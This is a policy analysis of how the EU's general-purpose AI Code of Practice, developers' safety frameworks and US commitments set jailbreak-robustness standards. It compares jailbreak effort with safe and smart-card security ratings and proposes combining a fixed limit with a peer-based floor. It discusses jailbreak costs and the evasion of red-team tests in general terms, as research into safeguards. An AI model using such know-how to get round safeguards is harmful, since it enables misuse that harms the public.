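The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its chapter on safety and security lets a developer skip some work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer must judge this separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

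A model can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment and the developer has judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The developer must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

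The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater.

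The developer must allow for measurement error and missing information, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. A qualifying model needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

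In practice, the reference will nearly always be the developer's own earlier model. The Code presumes that a developer knows another company's model well enough only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. Anthropic therefore couldn't have used GPT-5.5 as a reference for Fable 5. New flagship models will rarely qualify under the provision because they usually score higher than their predecessors, so it is more useful for smaller models and minor updates.

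The conditions cover jailbreaks less well than capability. The benchmarks seem meant to measure what a model can do, so a difference in safeguards counts mainly if the developer knows about it. A developer that hasn't tried the same jailbreaks on both models might not know that the new one is easier to break. Outside evaluators might notice, but the exemption means the developer doesn't have to use any.

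The Code deals better with the ratchet problem, in which many small increases add up to a large one. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, so on a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of it can't become the reference for the next one.

### The Code's other comparisons

The Code exempts a developer from its rules on protecting a model from theft if at least one downloadable model is more capable. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can already download. The exemption doesn't cover jailbreaks, so the developer still has a duty to prevent misuse.

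The Code also defines an attacker by effort, again only for theft. Developers must protect their models against outsiders comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Over three months, such a team would work about 4,800 hours. AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking the best-defended models, $14,200, is less than 2% of the team's budget. No developer has published evidence that its model would comply if the Code required the same resistance to jailbreaks as to theft.

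For jailbreaks, the Code requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It is more specific about testing. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Two developers could follow the same testing procedure, get very different results and both call their safeguards sufficient.

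The Code's relative standard is the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Developers must keep their risk-management frameworks at that level, and they recognise that their safeguards will often have to reach it too. The requirement should therefore rise for everyone as the best companies improve, but the Code doesn't name a test for identifying who has fallen behind.

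The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are not on the list, so they have to show compliance with the Act in other ways. The code's text appears not to have been revised, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, which interprets the commitments, still uses their original numbers.

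The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and says one set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. It has so far only requested information, but its decisions in such cases could gradually give "sufficiently robust" a practical meaning.

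### What companies may do when a rival moves first

The big developers' safety policies also cover what happens when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

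The last condition compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of the weakest dangerous competitor instead of the strongest. If a jailbreak costs $58 for the competitor's model and $14,000 for OpenAI's, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they cost $100 to break, and they would still be more protective. The condition on overall risk might rule out so large a cut, but it depends on a judgement about marginal risk, and once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any further model can seem to add little risk.

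The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It adds that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. This clause is looser than OpenAI's and states no minimum.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate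 safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition depends on how capable competitors' models are, so a close race weakens the commitment regardless of anyone's safeguards.

These policies change often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy as current in November 2025, three months before the rewrite. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person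 guiding each step. The classification requires stronger safeguards, but the threshold measures what the model can do, not how hard it is to jailbreak.

A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has done so gives the next company the same reason to lower its own. Three developers with clauses like OpenAI's could each weaken their safeguards in turn, always staying slightly above the weakest, without any of them breaking its policy.

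### American commitments without a number

In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary early access for the government and a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse. Early access and the clearinghouse may help officials learn about weaknesses sooner, but neither defines how hard a model should be to jailbreak. The closest thing to a relative rule was an unnamed official's bar for Mythos-level models, which concerned only capability.

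When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised a "common industry bar". It said it would contribute evaluations, tools and good practice to a shared, voluntary standard, but it proposed no figure. It also argued that strong regulation should eventually make such rules binding on every frontier developer. A company with strong safeguards has a commercial interest in a bar that competitors must also meet, though that doesn't make the idea a bad one.

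The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own procedures, but would need a separate standard to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

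### Safes and smart cards

Other industries have long sold products known to be breakable by a skilled attacker. The American testing company Underwriters Laboratories rates safes by how long they resist attack. To earn the TL-30 rating, a safe's door must hold for 30 minutes against a specified set of hand and power tools. The 30 minutes include only the time testers spend working on the safe, and a hole of six square inches counts as entry. The TRTL-30 rating adds cutting torches to the tools.

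The owner can use such a rating to work out how quickly somebody has to respond, but it doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable. If guards can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, a 30-minute safe is probably good enough, but it may not be in an unattended building.

Smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, have a more detailed system under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The European guidance *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* assigns points to an attack based on the time it takes, the attacker's skill, the inside knowledge required, the number of cards used up and the equipment. Evaluators score discovering the attack and repeating it later separately, then add the two scores. For the highest rating, every practical attack the evaluators know of must score at least 31 points.

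In a widely used version of the points table, AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 might get 9 points for discovery: 1 for taking less than a day, 5 for expert skill, 2 for restricted information and 1 for standard equipment. This is only an illustration, since nobody has rated a language model this way. Repetition would add no points, because someone who copies the finished prompt needs no skill, no restricted information and hardly any time. Even a jailbreak that took several experts more than a month, with closely guarded information and custom-built equipment, would get 5 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 23 points for discovery. Its total would still fall short of 31, because repetition would add nothing.

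Ratings for physical products don't carry over to AI models mainly because jailbreaks can be copied. If 100 burglars each attack a 30-minute safe, they need 50 hours between them, and each one risks being caught. With a jailbreak that takes six hours to find, only the first criminal has to spend the six hours. Once the technique is public, the other 99 can each use it in a few minutes.

A developer can also change a hosted model after release, whereas a manufacturer can't strengthen the safes it has already sold. The developer can block a reported jailbreak for every user overnight, but it can loosen a classifier just as quickly, and then an earlier rating no longer describes the product. A jailbreak rating would therefore need to name the version and the test date, and the tester would have to repeat at least part of the work after any significant change to the safeguards. An open-weight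 model's rating would last longer but would usually be very low.

The format of these standards still suits AI models. They specify the attacker's tools and knowledge and the result that counts as a break, and they assign grades instead of a single pass or fail. A rating for models could combine the hours needed to find a jailbreak with the time the developer needs to detect and block it. The developer's response time, which is rarely published, would correspond to the guards' arrival time.

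### Achievable, but perhaps not safe

The best argument for relative rules is that they demand only what somebody has already done. Timm and colleagues think such a minimum is much simpler to set than the right overall level of robustness, because setting that level requires detailed study of attackers and risks. Relative rules also let regulators act before people agree on how much risk society should accept.

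Such a rule can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that accepts such overhead while its competitors don't will be under pressure to cut back, and that pressure eases if all of them have to accept it.

Comparing models can't show that the best one is secure enough. If every model gives usable help with a biological weapon after a day's work by an expert, all of them meet a peer-based standard. AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks makes this a realistic worry. A standard based on improvement over a previous model has the same limitation, because doubling the time needed for a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 20 is real progress but makes very little difference to an attacker.

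Rankings can also draw attention away from the weakest model. An attacker who can choose among four models will use the easiest one to break, so raising the time needed to break the strongest from 100 hours to 200 doesn't help if another takes 10 minutes. To reduce the total risk, a rule has to make the weakest model more secure, which favours a minimum standard for everyone over a prize for the leader.

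Absolute rules avoid the problem of shared weakness but are harder to set. Requiring that a jailbreak take a minimum amount of effort is more realistic than requiring that none exist, but someone has to choose the minimum, and there is little evidence about how much time and money real attackers would spend.

### A fixed limit and a rising floor

The two approaches can work together. For the gravest harms, such as help that would let a novice build a weapon capable of killing thousands, a regulator could fix a minimum level of effort, A, that doesn't depend on what competitors achieve. For everything else, and on top of that minimum, developers would have to match a floor, F, based on their peers. The requirement for the gravest harms would then be

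max(A, F)

Suppose the limit A is 100 expert hours and the peer-based floor is currently 40. A model that takes 60 hours to jailbreak meets the floor but not the limit, so its developer can't offer that capability to the public, even though competitors are no better. If peer models later take 200 hours to jailbreak, the floor becomes the stricter requirement. To check a limit of 100 hours, testers would have to spend about 300 hours per model trying and failing to jailbreak it, which is expensive but feasible for a few leading models.

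A developer that misses the limit could still restrict the capability to verified users or remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data.

The floor would be easier to maintain as a list of attacks than as a number of hours. The hours needed to break a model tend to fall as attackers get better tools, so a floor that could only rise might become impossible to meet through no fault of the developers. With a list, the regulator could add an attack whenever two or more companies learn to block it, and give the rest a few months' notice. The regulator would have to keep part of the list secret so that developers couldn't pass by training against those exact attacks, and cap refusals of harmless requests so that they couldn't pass by blocking whole subjects.

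The leading companies could use such a floor to burden smaller competitors, since their own choices would determine what everyone else has to build. Requiring an independent body to show that each new defense stops serious misuse at a reasonable cost would limit this risk.

The European code already has parts of a standard that is both absolute and relative. Developers must define levels of risk, withhold any model whose risks are unacceptable, and keep up with the state of the art. However, each developer decides what is acceptable, so the absolute limit can differ between companies.

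OpenAI suggested something closer to a common limit on 1 December 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared standards under which developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They also want adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, so the standards would need a separate jailbreak test. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

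Open-weight models would be the hardest case for any combined rule. Their safeguards usually fail within hours, so a limit of 100 hours would in effect ban the release of open weights with the most dangerous capabilities, unless the developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model. People would disagree about whether this ban was the rule's purpose or its main drawback. A regulator would have to apply the limit before release, because nobody can add safeguards to copies already downloaded.
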